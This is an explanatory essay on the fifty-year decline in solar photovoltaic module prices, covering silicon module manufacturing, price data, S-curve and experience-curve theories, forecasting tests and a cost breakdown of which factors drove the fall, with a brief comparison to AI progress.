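# Solar photovoltaic cost declines: a long trend within one technology, and whether deep learning resembles it

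## Solar modules, their fifty-year price record and the S-curve debate

Photovoltaic cells turn light directly into electricity. Nearly all of them are thin slices of crystalline silicon, which manufacturers wire together behind glass and sell as modules, the flat panels on roofs and in solar farms. Since the mid-1970s, the price of a module per unit of electrical power has fallen by more than 99 percent after inflation, while the basic product has remained silicon cells under glass. Scholars of technology disagree about whether improvement on that scale normally needs a succession of different technologies, and the silicon module is one of the clearer test cases.

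### From quartz to panel

Production starts with quartz, which smelters heat with carbon in an electric furnace to make silicon that is about 99 percent pure. This is still far too impure for a solar cell, because traces of metal trap the electric charges that the cell should deliver. Chemical plants turn the silicon into a gas, distil it and recover the purified silicon. In the Siemens process, the usual method, the gas flows over hot silicon rods in a sealed reactor and deposits silicon on them until they are thick enough to break up. A newer method, the fluidised-bed reactor, grows small silicon beads that float in a rising stream of gas. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, or ITRPV (2026), an annual survey of the silicon industry, put this method's market share at about 15 percent in 2025. Both methods produce polysilicon, a very pure material made of many small crystals,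 which is the most expensive material in a cell.

Crystal growers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, dip a seed crystal into it and draw the seed slowly upward as it turns. The melt freezes onto the seed in the same orientation, so the whole ingot, a cylinder that can be several metres long, is a single crystal. Saws trim the cylinder to a squarish column, and a web of fine diamond-coated wire slices the column into wafers less than a fifth of a millimetre thick. Each cut turns some silicon to dust, so thinner wires waste less of it. Cutting thinner wafers also gives more of them per kilogram of polysilicon. ITRPV forecasts that silicon use per wafer will fall by about another quarter within ten years, mostly because the wafers will be thinner.

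A wafer becomes a cell when it gains an internal electric field. The ingot contains a trace of one additive, such as boron or phosphorus, and the cell maker adds a different one to a face of the wafer. This creates two layers of opposite electrical type that meet at a junction. Light knocks electrons loose in the silicon, the field at the junction drives them to one side, and fine printed lines of silver carry them to a circuit. Module makers solder dozens of cells into strings, seal them in plastic between a front pane of glass and a backing, and fit a frame and a connector box. Current modules are rated at up to 730 watts.

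That rating is in peak watts, meaning watts of output in a standard test with light of 1,000 watts per square metre (roughly a bright noon sun) and the cell at 25 °C. Night, cloud and heat keep average output in the field far below the rating. The modules that ITRPV describes as today's mainstream convert about 23.5 percent of the light that reaches them, so a square metre yields about 235 peak watts. The price per peak watt can therefore fall if a square metre of panel becomes cheaper to make or delivers more watts.

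### The price record

The longest public series is Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), which runs from 1975 to 2024 and counts the panel alone, without installation or other equipment. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) reproduces an earlier release of it year by year, in constant 2021 dollars. Some of its values are these:

| Year | Module price, 2021 US$ per peak watt |
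|---|---|
| 1975 | 115.28 |
| 1980 | 31.88 |
| 1990 | 10.53 |
| 2000 | 5.66 |
| 2004 | 4.11 |
| 2008 | 4.15 |
| 2012 | 0.95 |
| 2021 | 0.27 |

The price of solar modules fell very unevenly. It fell by more than two thirds in the five years to 1980 and by almost half over the 1990s, stayed flat from 2004 to 2008, and then fell by more than three quarters in four years. The trend looks straighter on a plot of price against the total quantity of modules ever made, which is the relationship Swanson's law describes.

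The industry's own roadmap, ITRPV, extends the record to the end of 2025, when it gives a weighted average spot price of $0.09 per peak watt in 2025 dollars. According to energyefficiency.ie, an earlier edition put the price at $0.228 at the end of 2022 and $0.118 a year later. By the end of 2024 it was about $0.08. ITRPV attributes the 2024 drop partly to overcapacity and the small rise in 2025 to market regulation in China, so the price also reflects how badly sellers need to sell. At $0.09 per watt, a 730-watt module costs about $66, compared with about $84,000 at the 1975 price.

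Together, the two sources imply that prices fell well over a thousandfold in fifty years, or about 13 percent a year on average. The comparison is rough because they correct for inflation with different indices. It also slightly understates the decline, since a 2025 dollar buys less than a 2021 dollar. Our World in Data's series combines three datasets, one for 1975–2003, another for 2004–2009, and a benchmark of European prices from 2010. The label on the last dataset suggests that its figures until late 2013 are for thin-film panels, a rival to crystalline silicon, so the exact slope for those years may be less reliable.

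The early figures are even less reliable. For 1976, Gapminder's copy gives $86.73 in 2021 dollars. An older release, Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, gives $106.09 in 2019 dollars, and a chart that draws on the industry roadmap, Delphi234's *Swansons law*, gives $104 in 2015 dollars. Converting them all to the same dollars widens the gap to roughly a third. This matters little here, though it would be a serious discrepancy in most economic series. The whole decline amounts to about ten halvings of the price, and the disagreement about 1976 is equivalent to less than half of one halving.

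### Stacked S-curves

Management scholars have long described the life of a technology as an S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) summarises Richard Foster's 1986 version, which plots a technology's best performance to date against time. In this account, progress is slow while engineers struggle with early technical problems. It speeds up once they have solved the worst of these and the technology attracts researchers and money. Eventually it slows again, because the technology reaches limits of scale or size, or because firms start investing in alternatives.

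If every technology follows such a path, a trend that lasts for many decades needs explaining. The usual explanation is that the trend is a stack of S-curves. Each technology improves for a while and then flattens, and a successor that works differently overtakes it and continues the trend. In computing, for example, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors, and the cost of a calculation fell throughout. Over a long enough period, the stacked curves look like one smooth line. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak form of this claim, that some long trends happened this way. The strong form is that all long trends must happen this way, so a trend stops if no such successor arrives.

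The economist Giovanni Dosi brought the word "paradigm" into this literature in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He defines a technological paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a certain class of problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials, and a trajectory as the normal course of improvement within that pattern. These definitions set no limit on how far a trajectory can go. Sood and colleagues place Dosi among the writers who see technical change as an accumulation of minor improvements, and his later work has the same emphasis. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, open with Bernard de Mandeville's remark from the early eighteenth century that people credit the design of a warship to individual genius when they should credit the long experience of generations of builders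 no cleverer than anyone else.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II*, a study of the disk drive industry, Clayton Christensen (1992) distinguished new components from new architectures, meaning new ways of fitting the parts of a product together. Newcomers had an advantage over established firms when the architecture changed, but not when only a component did. The product was still a disk drive after either kind of change. A product can keep its name and purpose while something fairly basic about it is replaced, so the fact that solar panels are still called solar panels does not show that the underlying technology has stayed the same.

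Sood and colleagues collected data on technologies in six markets (lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries) and tried to predict the last five years of each from the years before. They compared smooth curves, including the standard S-shaped ones, with a model in which performance stays flat for a time and then jumps. Across 25 technologies, the jump model predicted better than the traditional S-curve methods. This is evidence against smooth S-curves, but weaker evidence for stacked S-curves, because the jumps occur within a single technology and the study counts any improvement as a step, however small. Technologies that had already taken many steps also tended to take smaller ones at shorter intervals, which looks more like steady refinement. The data also favour the jump model because they track the best performance on the market, which stays flat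 until a better product appears. Solar was not in the sample, and an average price behaves differently from a record of the best product.

The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because, if long trends need new paradigms, AI progress depends on someone finding a successor to present methods. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced earlier designs in this way. But progress may not need a successor if many small steps can add up to a thousandfold gain within one technology.

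### What would count as a paradigm switch

Solar looks like a counterexample to the strong claim because prices have fallen steeply for decades and no successor has replaced crystalline silicon, which still had about 98 percent of the market in 2025, by ITRPV's estimate. Whether it is a counterexample depends on what one would accept as evidence against the claim.

The clearest evidence that the fifty-year price trend is a stack of S-curves would be a change of working principle, such as another light-absorbing material displacing silicon. But cells of the 1970s and cells of today both rely on a junction in a wafer of crystalline silicon. Changes in cell design are harder to classify. The recent shift from the PERC cell design to TOPCon rearranged the layers and contacts on the wafer but kept the same material and product. A defender of stacked S-curves could say that each design is a small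 S-curve of its own, and that silicon has therefore been through several paradigms. This argument has some merit, but it removes most of the claim's content. If any improvement that starts slowly and tails off is a paradigm, then "trends need new paradigms" means only that trends need improvements, which nobody doubted. The claim has consequences only if a new paradigm means that a different basic principle or architecture replaced the old one.

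Silicon could pass that test and still be a poor example of progress by small steps, because two or three inventions within the silicon module might account for most of the decline. The sensible unit for dividing the credit is the halving, or in technical terms the log share, since a buyer gains as much, proportionally, when the price goes from 20 cents to 10 as when it goes from $100 to $50. An invention that cuts the price in half accounts for about a tenth of a decline of ten halvings, whenever it arrives. Measuring in dollars would give most of the credit to the earliest inventions, because nearly three quarters of the fall from 1975 had already happened by 1980. If a handful of inventions accounted for six or seven of the ten halvings, the case for small steps would be weak.

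The stacking story predicts that the old technology flattens and a new one takes over, and both must happen for it to hold. During the flat stretch from 2004 to 2008, the price rose from $4.11 to a peak of $4.56 in 2007, and an observer with only the price series could reasonably have concluded that silicon had matured. ITRPV attributes the large departures from trend between 2003 and 2012 to market fluctuations, and when the price started falling again, the modules were still overwhelmingly silicon.

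Where solar modules sit on an S-curve also depends on whether the curve tracks efficiency or price. Foster's theory is about performance, and the closest measure of a module's performance is its efficiency, which has a physical ceiling. ITRPV projects that modules with a single light-absorbing junction will reach 26.3 percent in the next ten years, only about a tenth higher than today's efficiency, which looks like the upper end of an S-curve. Price per peak watt has no such ceiling, only a floor that depends on the cost of materials, energy, labour and factories. Silicon may therefore be close to its efficiency limit while its price still has a good way to fall.

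## The experience curve: formula, forecasts and the question of cause

Forecasters usually rely on the experience curve, a plot of price against cumulative output, to judge how much further module prices can fall. But the curve is only a statistical regularity, and economists disagree about whether making more modules caused prices to fall.

### Wright's formula

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the relationship in 1936 in a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. It is:

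cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, cumulative production is the number of units made so far, and b is a constant that sets how steeply cost falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(cost) = log(a) − b × log(cumulative production), which is a straight line with slope −b. People therefore draw experience curves with logarithmic scales on both axes and use the slope to find b.

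The learning rate is the proportion by which cost falls when cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production rises from Q to 2Q, cost goes from a × Q^(−b) to a × (2Q)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times the old cost. The learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−b), whether an industry goes from one megawatt to two or from a million megawatts to two million. When b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent, and it takes 1/b doublings, or about three, to halve the cost. Each doubling takes twice as many modules as the one before, so the saving from each additional module keeps shrinking even though the learning rate is constant.

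Swanson's law is Wright's formula applied to solar modules, with a learning rate of about 20 percent. *The Economist* apparently coined the name in late 2012, after Richard Swanson, the engineer who founded the American panel maker SunPower. Swanson had been showing plots of this relationship at technical conferences for several years, and analysts had reportedly drawn experience curves for photovoltaics as early as 1975.

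Twenty percent was also the usual figure in other industries. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) think the early studies behind this figure almost certainly used a biased selection of products. For solar, though, the figure has held up fairly well. They cite a 2013 review in which earlier solar estimates averaged 20.2 percent, and their own estimate is 23 percent.

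### The next doubling

ITRPV fits a learning rate of 26.0 percent to module prices from 1976 to 2025, or a b of about 0.43. At that rate the price halves with every 2.3 doublings of output, so the roughly ten halvings since the mid-1970s correspond to about 23 doublings.

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had shipped a total of 3,178 gigawatts of modules (a gigawatt is a billion watts), including 706 gigawatts in 2025. If they keep shipping 706 gigawatts a year, the total will double in about four and a half years (3,178 ÷ 706). The price would then have fallen 26 percent, from 9 cents per watt to a little under 7, or about 6.5 percent a year.

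The doubling after that, from 6,356 gigawatts, would take nine years, and the following one eighteen. With the learning rate still at 26 percent, the yearly price decline would slow to about 3.3 percent and then 1.7 percent. Past doublings were much faster. Cumulative shipments were 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2003 and doubled ten times in the next 22 years, or once every 2.2 years. This was possible only because annual shipments were growing exponentially. That growth has now paused (shipments in 2024 were 703 gigawatts).

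Even if growth resumes, the number of doublings left is limited. In an ITRPV scenario, solar power supplies about 69 percent of the world's primary energy in 2050. This would require 63.4 terawatts of installed panels, roughly twenty times everything shipped so far, or a little more than four doublings, leaving replacements aside. If the price fell 26 percent with each doubling, it would reach about 2.5 cents per watt. That is an average decline of 5 percent a year over 25 years, compared with about 13 percent a year over the past fifty.

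Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the deployment of a successful technology usually follows an S-curve, with a long period of exponential growth that slows as the market fills up. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more slowly too, because cumulative production takes longer to double. A chart of price against time would flatten just as if silicon had reached its technical limits, even if each doubling still cut costs by the same percentage. Judging whether a technology has matured therefore requires looking at cumulative production as well as time.

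### Prices, costs and the choice of dates

The learning rate depends heavily on the years used to calculate it. For 2006 to 2025 alone, ITRPV's figure is 40.8 percent. ITRPV starts this second calculation in 2006 because it regards that year as the end of a period of scarce silicon and the beginning of mass production in China. Those are reasonable grounds for expecting a new trend, but starting in 2006 also steepens the line, because a polysilicon shortage had raised prices at the start of the period and a glut had lowered them by the end.

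| Estimate | Learning rate | Exponent b | Price after the next doubling, starting from 9 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swanson's law | 20% | 0.32 | 7.2 cents |
| Lafond and colleagues | 23% | 0.38 | 6.9 cents |
| ITRPV, 1976–2025 | 26.0% | 0.43 | 6.7 cents |
| ITRPV, 2006–2025 | 40.8% | 0.76 | 5.3 cents |

The first three estimates give very similar prices after one doubling but very different prices after 23. By then, a 20 percent learning rate would have cut the price by a factor of about 170, and a 26 percent rate by about 1,000.

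Wright's formula describes cost, but public data on manufacturers' costs are scarce, so solar experience curves normally use prices. Lafond and colleagues note that this biases the estimate whenever prices and costs change at different speeds, and they have clearly done so since 2022. At the end of 2025 the world's factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, more than twice what they shipped. *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Chinese modules sold below cost in 2024 and 2025, at 7 to 9 cents per watt. Manufacturers kept shipping them because idle production lines would have meant faster writedowns, and weaker firms would have run out of money first.

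In single years, the price can depart widely from the curve. During 2023 it fell by almost half. At a learning rate of 26 percent, experience alone would explain that fall only if cumulative shipments had more than quadrupled that year, and they less than doubled over the next two years. In 2025 cumulative shipments grew by 29 percent, which implied a price fall of about 10 percent, but the price rose by about 9 percent. The Chinese reforms behind that rise led to a freeze on new factories, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026).

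Other pressures on prices in 2026 had just as little to do with experience. Shaw lists volatile silver prices, the return of value-added tax on Chinese exports and the failure of a plan to reduce polysilicon capacity. By PV Tech's figures, the silver in a cell cost about 2.5 cents per watt in June 2026, or more than a quarter of the module price at the end of 2025, and silver had been 50% more expensive in January.

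The long-run learning rate is less sensitive to these episodes than it might seem. If the true cost at the end of 2025 was 25 percent above the selling price, correcting for the gap would lower the learning rate over all 23 doublings from 26.0 to about 25.3 percent. The rate since 2006, which covers fewer than ten doublings, would fall by about one and a half percentage points. Below-cost selling therefore makes recent prices a poor guide to the next few points on the curve, but it explains very little of the thousandfold decline.

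### Forecasts tested against the past

A formula can fit fifty years of prices and still forecast badly, so researchers usually test it by hindcasting. They pick a past year, fit the formula only to data from before it, and compare the forecasts with the prices that followed.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas. One was Wright's law, and another was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. (Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip.) A third, by Goddard, used annual instead of cumulative production, which assumes that progress comes purely from economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with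 a one-year lag and two formulas that combined cumulative production with either time or annual production.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, but accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the formula. Goddard's formula was worse over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production helps predict costs in ways that the industry's current size does not. Since it was not much worse, economies of scale probably account for a good part of what makes costs predictable. The economist William Nordhaus's formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison because it overfitted.

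How wrong such a forecast is likely to be was the subject of Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They treated Moore's law as a random walk, in which the logarithm of cost falls by the same average amount each year and a random shock is added on top. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole later path. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to:

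τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which more past data can't remove. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum is 30 when the trend is estimated from five yearly changes and about 13 when it is estimated from 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using only six years of data for each forecast. They made 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version predicts. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year.

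They forecast that solar modules, which had been getting cheaper by about 10 percent a year, would keep doing so at about the same rate. They gave only about a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. Their formula also gives a forecast for 2025, with a median of about 25 cents per watt in 2013 dollars and a 95 percent range from about 5 cents to $1.20. The actual price at the end of 2025 was 6 or 7 cents in the same dollars, just inside the bottom of the range. The range was fairly easy to hit, since its top is more than twenty times its bottom. Forecasts of this kind are useful for the direction and rough pace of a trend, but they are generally too imprecise for a company to use in planning a factory.

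Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law the same way, on 51 technologies. They gave the formula the actual production figures for the forecast years, which no real forecaster has. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law.

The case for simple formulas is stronger when they are compared with the alternatives. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine energy-modelling teams of how fast the cost of complete solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The actual decline was 15 percent a year, which reduced costs by about 80 percent over the decade, compared with about 23 percent at the average projected rate. The teams did not mean their projections as forecasts. Models of this type often contain Wright's law, but modellers typically add limits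 on how fast solar can spread and floors on its cost, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Way and colleagues also mention a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, that used plain Wright's law and came much closer than any of the model projections.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with the Moore and Wright formulas for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

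These tests have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. Much of the data came from published experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product that got cheaper. The results are therefore good evidence that technologies that have been improving tend to keep improving at a similar rate, but not that anyone could have picked out solar in 1960 as a technology that would improve.

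A successful forecast also doesn't show how the improvement came about. The hindcasts used no information about inventions, and the same formulas worked fairly well for transistors, plastics and solar modules. A straight experience curve could result from hundreds of small refinements, or from a few large inventions that happened to come at the right intervals. The straightness of solar's curve is therefore weak evidence against stacked S-curves, and the case against them has to depend on what changed inside the module.

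### Output or time

Whether to subsidise solar panels depends partly on whether Wright's or Moore's law is right. If Wright's law is right and describes a cause, buying more panels will make the price fall sooner, whereas under Moore's law the price will fall on schedule whatever buyers do. But the hindcasts barely distinguish between the two laws, for a reason Devendra Sahal worked out in 1979.

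Suppose that cost falls exponentially at a rate k, so that cost = C₀ × e^(−kt), while cumulative production Q grows exponentially at a rate g, so that Q = Q₀ × e^(gt). The second equation gives the time t as ln(Q/Q₀)/g. Putting this into the first gives:

cost = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−k/g)

This is Wright's law with b = k/g. Any industry in which both trends are exponential will produce a straight experience curve, even if output has no influence on cost.

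Solar fits this description closely. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of the module price fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Dividing the first by the second gives a b of 0.38, the same as their direct estimate from Wright's law, so their Moore and Wright forecasts for solar are almost identical. Nagy and colleagues found a similarly close match across their whole database.

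Fluctuations in annual production seldom help distinguish the effect of experience on costs from that of time, because experience is measured by cumulative production. A year of poor sales noticeably lowers annual output but hardly affects the cumulative total. Lafond and colleagues show mathematically that cumulative production always grows more steadily than annual production, so it tends to look like a smooth exponential trend even in a fairly turbulent industry.

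Separating the laws requires industries whose production stops growing exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues did not have enough of them. Solar could become one. If shipments stay at 706 gigawatts a year, cumulative shipments will take about thirteen and a half years to double twice. Wright's law, at a 26 percent decline per doubling, would then predict a price of about 5 cents per watt, while Moore's law, at the yearly rate that Lafond and colleagues measured, would predict less than 2 cents. Solar alone could not decide between the laws, though, because its prices are so volatile that this gap is only about 1.4 standard deviations of the expected forecast error over that period.

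### Does production cause the fall?

Nordhaus (2014) argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that data on cost and output cannot properly separate learning from technical progress that comes from elsewhere, and that the usual method generally overstates learning. Part of the problem is that lower prices also increase output, because people buy more modules when they are cheaper.

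A hypothetical industry shows how serious this can be. Suppose that progress in other fields cuts the cost of a module by 10 percent a year, and that manufacturers learn nothing from making modules. Buyers take 2 percent more for every 1 percent that the price falls, and demand also grows by 10 percent a year for unrelated reasons, such as rising incomes. Output then grows by about 30 percent a year, and cumulative output soon grows at the same rate. The slope b is 10/30, which gives a learning rate of 21 percent. An analyst would find almost exactly Swanson's law, even though no learning had taken place. A government that bought extra panels to bring down the price would be wasting its money, because making more panels does not lower their cost in this industry.

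Costs do not always fall as production accumulates, and they can fall without much production, which also counts against a simple causal reading of the experience curve. The world has mined coal in enormous quantities, yet Farmer and Lafond find no long-term trend in its inflation-adjusted price over 150 years. Electricity from new nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive as the industry built more of them. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved significantly before much production experience had accumulated.

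The best reply comes from American military production during the Second World War, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* The armed forces ordered aircraft, ships and ammunition because of the war, so cheaper production was not the main reason for larger orders. Production also rose steeply and then declined. This breaks the usual link between output and time and lets researchers estimate the effect of each separately, according to a summary by INET Oxford, the economics institute where Lafond and Farmer work. Growing experience and progress that would have happened anyway were about equally important in lowering costs.

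This is good evidence against the extreme version of Nordhaus's objection, that the apparent learning is entirely an illusion, but it supports his milder point that standard estimates are too high. If the same split applied to solar, half of the slope would reflect experience, and the learning rate that a buyer could influence would be about 14 percent per doubling instead of 26. This is only a rough guide, because a few years of emergency weapons production may differ in many ways from fifty years of commercial panel-making.

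Way and colleagues defend the experience curve more modestly. They accept that cumulative production does not directly lower costs, and treat it as a proxy for causes that are harder to measure, such as research and general effort. The proxy is good enough for forecasting as long as it and the real causes continue to move together. It is less satisfactory as a basis for policy, because a government could raise production without raising research. Way and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis of the energy transition using Moore's law, under which policy has no effect on costs, and reached similar broad conclusions.

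Even where higher production does lower costs, it is also unclear what "learning" refers to. Workers and engineers may get better with practice, but a growing industry also builds larger factories and can bargain for cheaper materials. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, whose study of a large chemical producer Lafond and colleagues cite, proposed that a firm that has sold a lot of a product expects to sell more of it, and so has a stronger reason to pay for research into making it cheaply. The experience curve would look the same in each case, although in the last one most of the savings would come from research.

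## How the cost of a module breaks down and which parts fell

An experience curve relates a module's price to total production, so it can't show which parts of the product got cheaper. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) sets out an equation for the cost of a module, fills it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012, and calculates how much each variable contributed to the fall from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt. These are manufacturing costs in 2015 dollars, so changes in profit margins do not affect them.

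### The cost equation

Kavlak and colleagues sort costs into three groups. The first is silicon, and the second is every other material, such as glass, frames, silver paste and the slurry used in sawing. The third covers labour, electricity, maintenance and the depreciation of plant and equipment, all of which they expect to be cheaper per module in a larger factory. The cost per watt is then:

cost = α / (σ × A × η × y) × [A × v × ρ × p + c × A + p₀ × (K/K₀)^(−b)]

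The part in square brackets is the cost of one wafer together with its share of the rest of the module. Its first term is the cost of the silicon. A is the area of the wafer, ρ is the density of silicon (2.33 grams per cubic centimetre), p is the price of polysilicon, and v is the silicon usage, which is the thickness of the wafer divided by the fraction of the purified silicon that ends up in wafers. In 1980 a wafer was half a millimetre thick, but only 20 percent of the silicon ended up in wafers, so each wafer used as much silicon as a slab two and a half millimetres thick.

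In the second term, c is the cost of all other materials per unit of wafer area. In the third, K is the number of modules a typical factory makes in a year, K₀ is its value in 2012, and p₀ is what a factory of size K₀ spends per wafer on labour, power and equipment. The exponent b is 0.27, so doubling the size of a factory cuts these costs by 17 percent per wafer.

The fraction in front of the brackets converts cost per wafer into cost per watt. Sunlight in the standard test delivers σ, or 0.1 watts per square centimetre. The efficiency, η, is the fraction of that power that the module converts into electricity. The yield, y, is the fraction of production that the manufacturer does not scrap, and α is the fraction of the module's surface that the cells cover, about 0.9.

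| Variable | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency (η) | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Yield (y) | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Wafer area (A), cm² | 90 | 156 | 243 |
| Wafer thickness, micrometres | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Silicon that reaches the wafers | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Silicon usage (v), cm | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.04 |
| Polysilicon price (p), $ per kg | 126 | 36 | 26 |
| Other materials (c), $ per m² of wafer | about 610 | about 150 | about 90 |
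| Factory size (K), modules per year | 17,200 | 80,900 | 3,350,000 |
| Factory cost at 2012 size (p₀), $ per wafer | about 1.30 | about 1.65 | about 1.48 |

The silicon in a module cost about $11 per watt in 1980 and about 15 cents per watt in 2012. In 1980, a wafer of 90 square centimetres accounted for 100 square centimetres of module, which produced 0.8 watts at 8 percent efficiency. After scrap, that left 0.6 watts for each wafer the factory started, and each wafer used 52 grams of polysilicon, worth $6.60. By 2012, the wafer was 2.7 times larger but used only 23 grams of much cheaper polysilicon, and it yielded 3.9 watts after scrap.

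Kavlak and colleagues measured most of these variables directly, but not c or p₀. They took published estimates of materials' share of module cost (69 percent in 1980, 43 percent in 2001 and 65 percent in 2012), subtracted the cost of silicon, and attributed the rest of the materials cost to c. They derived p₀ from the remaining module cost. Errors in the other data therefore tend to carry over into c and p₀.

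### Dividing the credit

Once the equation is filled in, the total change in cost is easy to calculate, but it is harder to say how much of it each variable caused. The answer depends on which variable is assumed to change first, and either order is equally defensible. Kavlak and colleagues illustrate this with an invented cost that is the product of two variables. One falls from 10 to 5 and the other from 5 to 1, so the cost falls from 50 to 5. If the first variable changes first, it accounts for 25 of the reduction and the second for 20. If the second changes first, it accounts for 40 and the first for only 5.

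The way round this is to imagine both variables changing gradually and together, and to credit each one with its effect at every moment. For a cost that is a product of variables, this comes to a simple formula:

saving due to a variable = representative cost × ln(factor by which the variable cuts the cost)

The representative cost is the logarithmic mean of the cost at the start, C₁, and at the end, C₂:

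(C₁ − C₂) / (ln C₁ − ln C₂)

In the invented example this is 45 / ln(10), or 19.5. The first variable accounts for 19.5 × ln(2), or 13.5, and the second for 19.5 × ln(5), or 31.5, which add up to the full saving of 45. The logarithmic mean is the only choice of representative cost that makes the parts add up to the total. The split is exact if every variable changed by a steady percentage each year, and otherwise it is an approximation.

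A module has three such costs, so each needs its own logarithmic mean:

| Cost, 2015 $ per watt | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Logarithmic mean, 1980–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 10.88 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3.48 |
| Other materials | 9.17 | 1.19 | 0.56 | 3.91 |
| Factory costs | 9.01 | 2.33 | 0.38 | 4.94 |

Higher efficiency lowers all three costs per watt because the module produces more watts. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent between 1980 and 2001, which saved (3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) × ln(13/8), or about $5.99 per watt. Kavlak and colleagues give $5.96, and the difference is rounding. The same calculation for 2001 to 2012, when efficiency rose to 15.2 percent, gives 35 cents. The two periods together account for $6.30 of the total saving of $27.99, or 23 percent.

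In the first period, the price of polysilicon fell by a factor of 3.5, while efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6. But the polysilicon price affects only the silicon cost, so its contribution was 3.48 × ln(3.5), or about $4.36.

### Savings from 1980 to 2012

The full results are these, as shares of the total saving in each period and, for the whole period, in dollars per watt:

| Variable | Share, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 | Share, 1980–2012 | Saving, 1980–2012 |
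|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | $6.30 |
| Non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% | $5.95 |
| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% | $4.47 |
| Silicon usage | 15% | 8% | 14% | $4.02 |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% | $3.19 |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% | $3.15 |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | $1.95 |
| Factory cost at a given size (p₀) | −5% | 4% | −4% | −$1.06 |

Every variable accounts for less than a quarter of the total decline, and six account for more than a tenth each. In MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, Jessika Trancik, who led the work, stresses "the importance of having many different 'knobs' to turn". An industry with many ways to save money is less likely to exhaust them all at once.

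Plant size accounted for 8 percent of the cost decline in the first period and 36 percent in the second, although its contribution fell from $2.07 to $1.08 per watt. Its share rose partly because the other savings shrank even more. Factories also grew by a factor of 41 in the second period, compared with 4.7 in the first, and by 2001 the costs that depend on factory size made up 57 percent of the total. This change is hard to see in the column for 1980–2012, because 89 percent of the dollar saving came before 2001. The proportional declines were much closer, with the cost halving 2.8 times in the first period and 1.9 times in the second.

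Some of these shares are less certain than they look. The exponent of 0.27 is the midpoint of a range from 0.14 to 0.41, which comes from comparing a 10-megawatt factory with a planned 100-megawatt one. Kavlak and colleagues apply this exponent to factories of 1,000 megawatts. The contribution of plant size is proportional to the exponent, so plant size's share for 2001–2012 could be from 19 to 55 percent, and p₀'s share would change by the opposite amount.

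The breakdown also depends on an uncertain 1980 price for polysilicon. Kavlak and colleagues averaged estimates of $66, $150 and $162 per kilogram. With $66 alone, the same method lowers the contribution of silicon price in the first period from 18 percent to about 5, and raises that of non-silicon materials from 22 percent to about 39. In their own sensitivity tests, they mostly varied one input at a time by 20 percent. The results changed less, though the two largest contributors, efficiency and non-silicon materials, sometimes switched order.

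Using only three dates also leaves out much of what happened between them. The polysilicon shortage, for example, began and ended between 2001 and 2012, so it hardly shows up.

How evenly the savings are spread also depends on how finely one divides the cost. Efficiency could be split into voltage, current and a third electrical measure, each with a smaller share of the savings. If silicon price and silicon usage were combined, they would form the largest category, at 30 percent. But the largest categories are the most mixed. "Non-silicon materials" covers everything from crucibles to junction boxes, and efficiency rose through many separate changes to the surface of the cell and the construction of the module. Dividing these categories further would probably make the decline look more like an accumulation of small savings.

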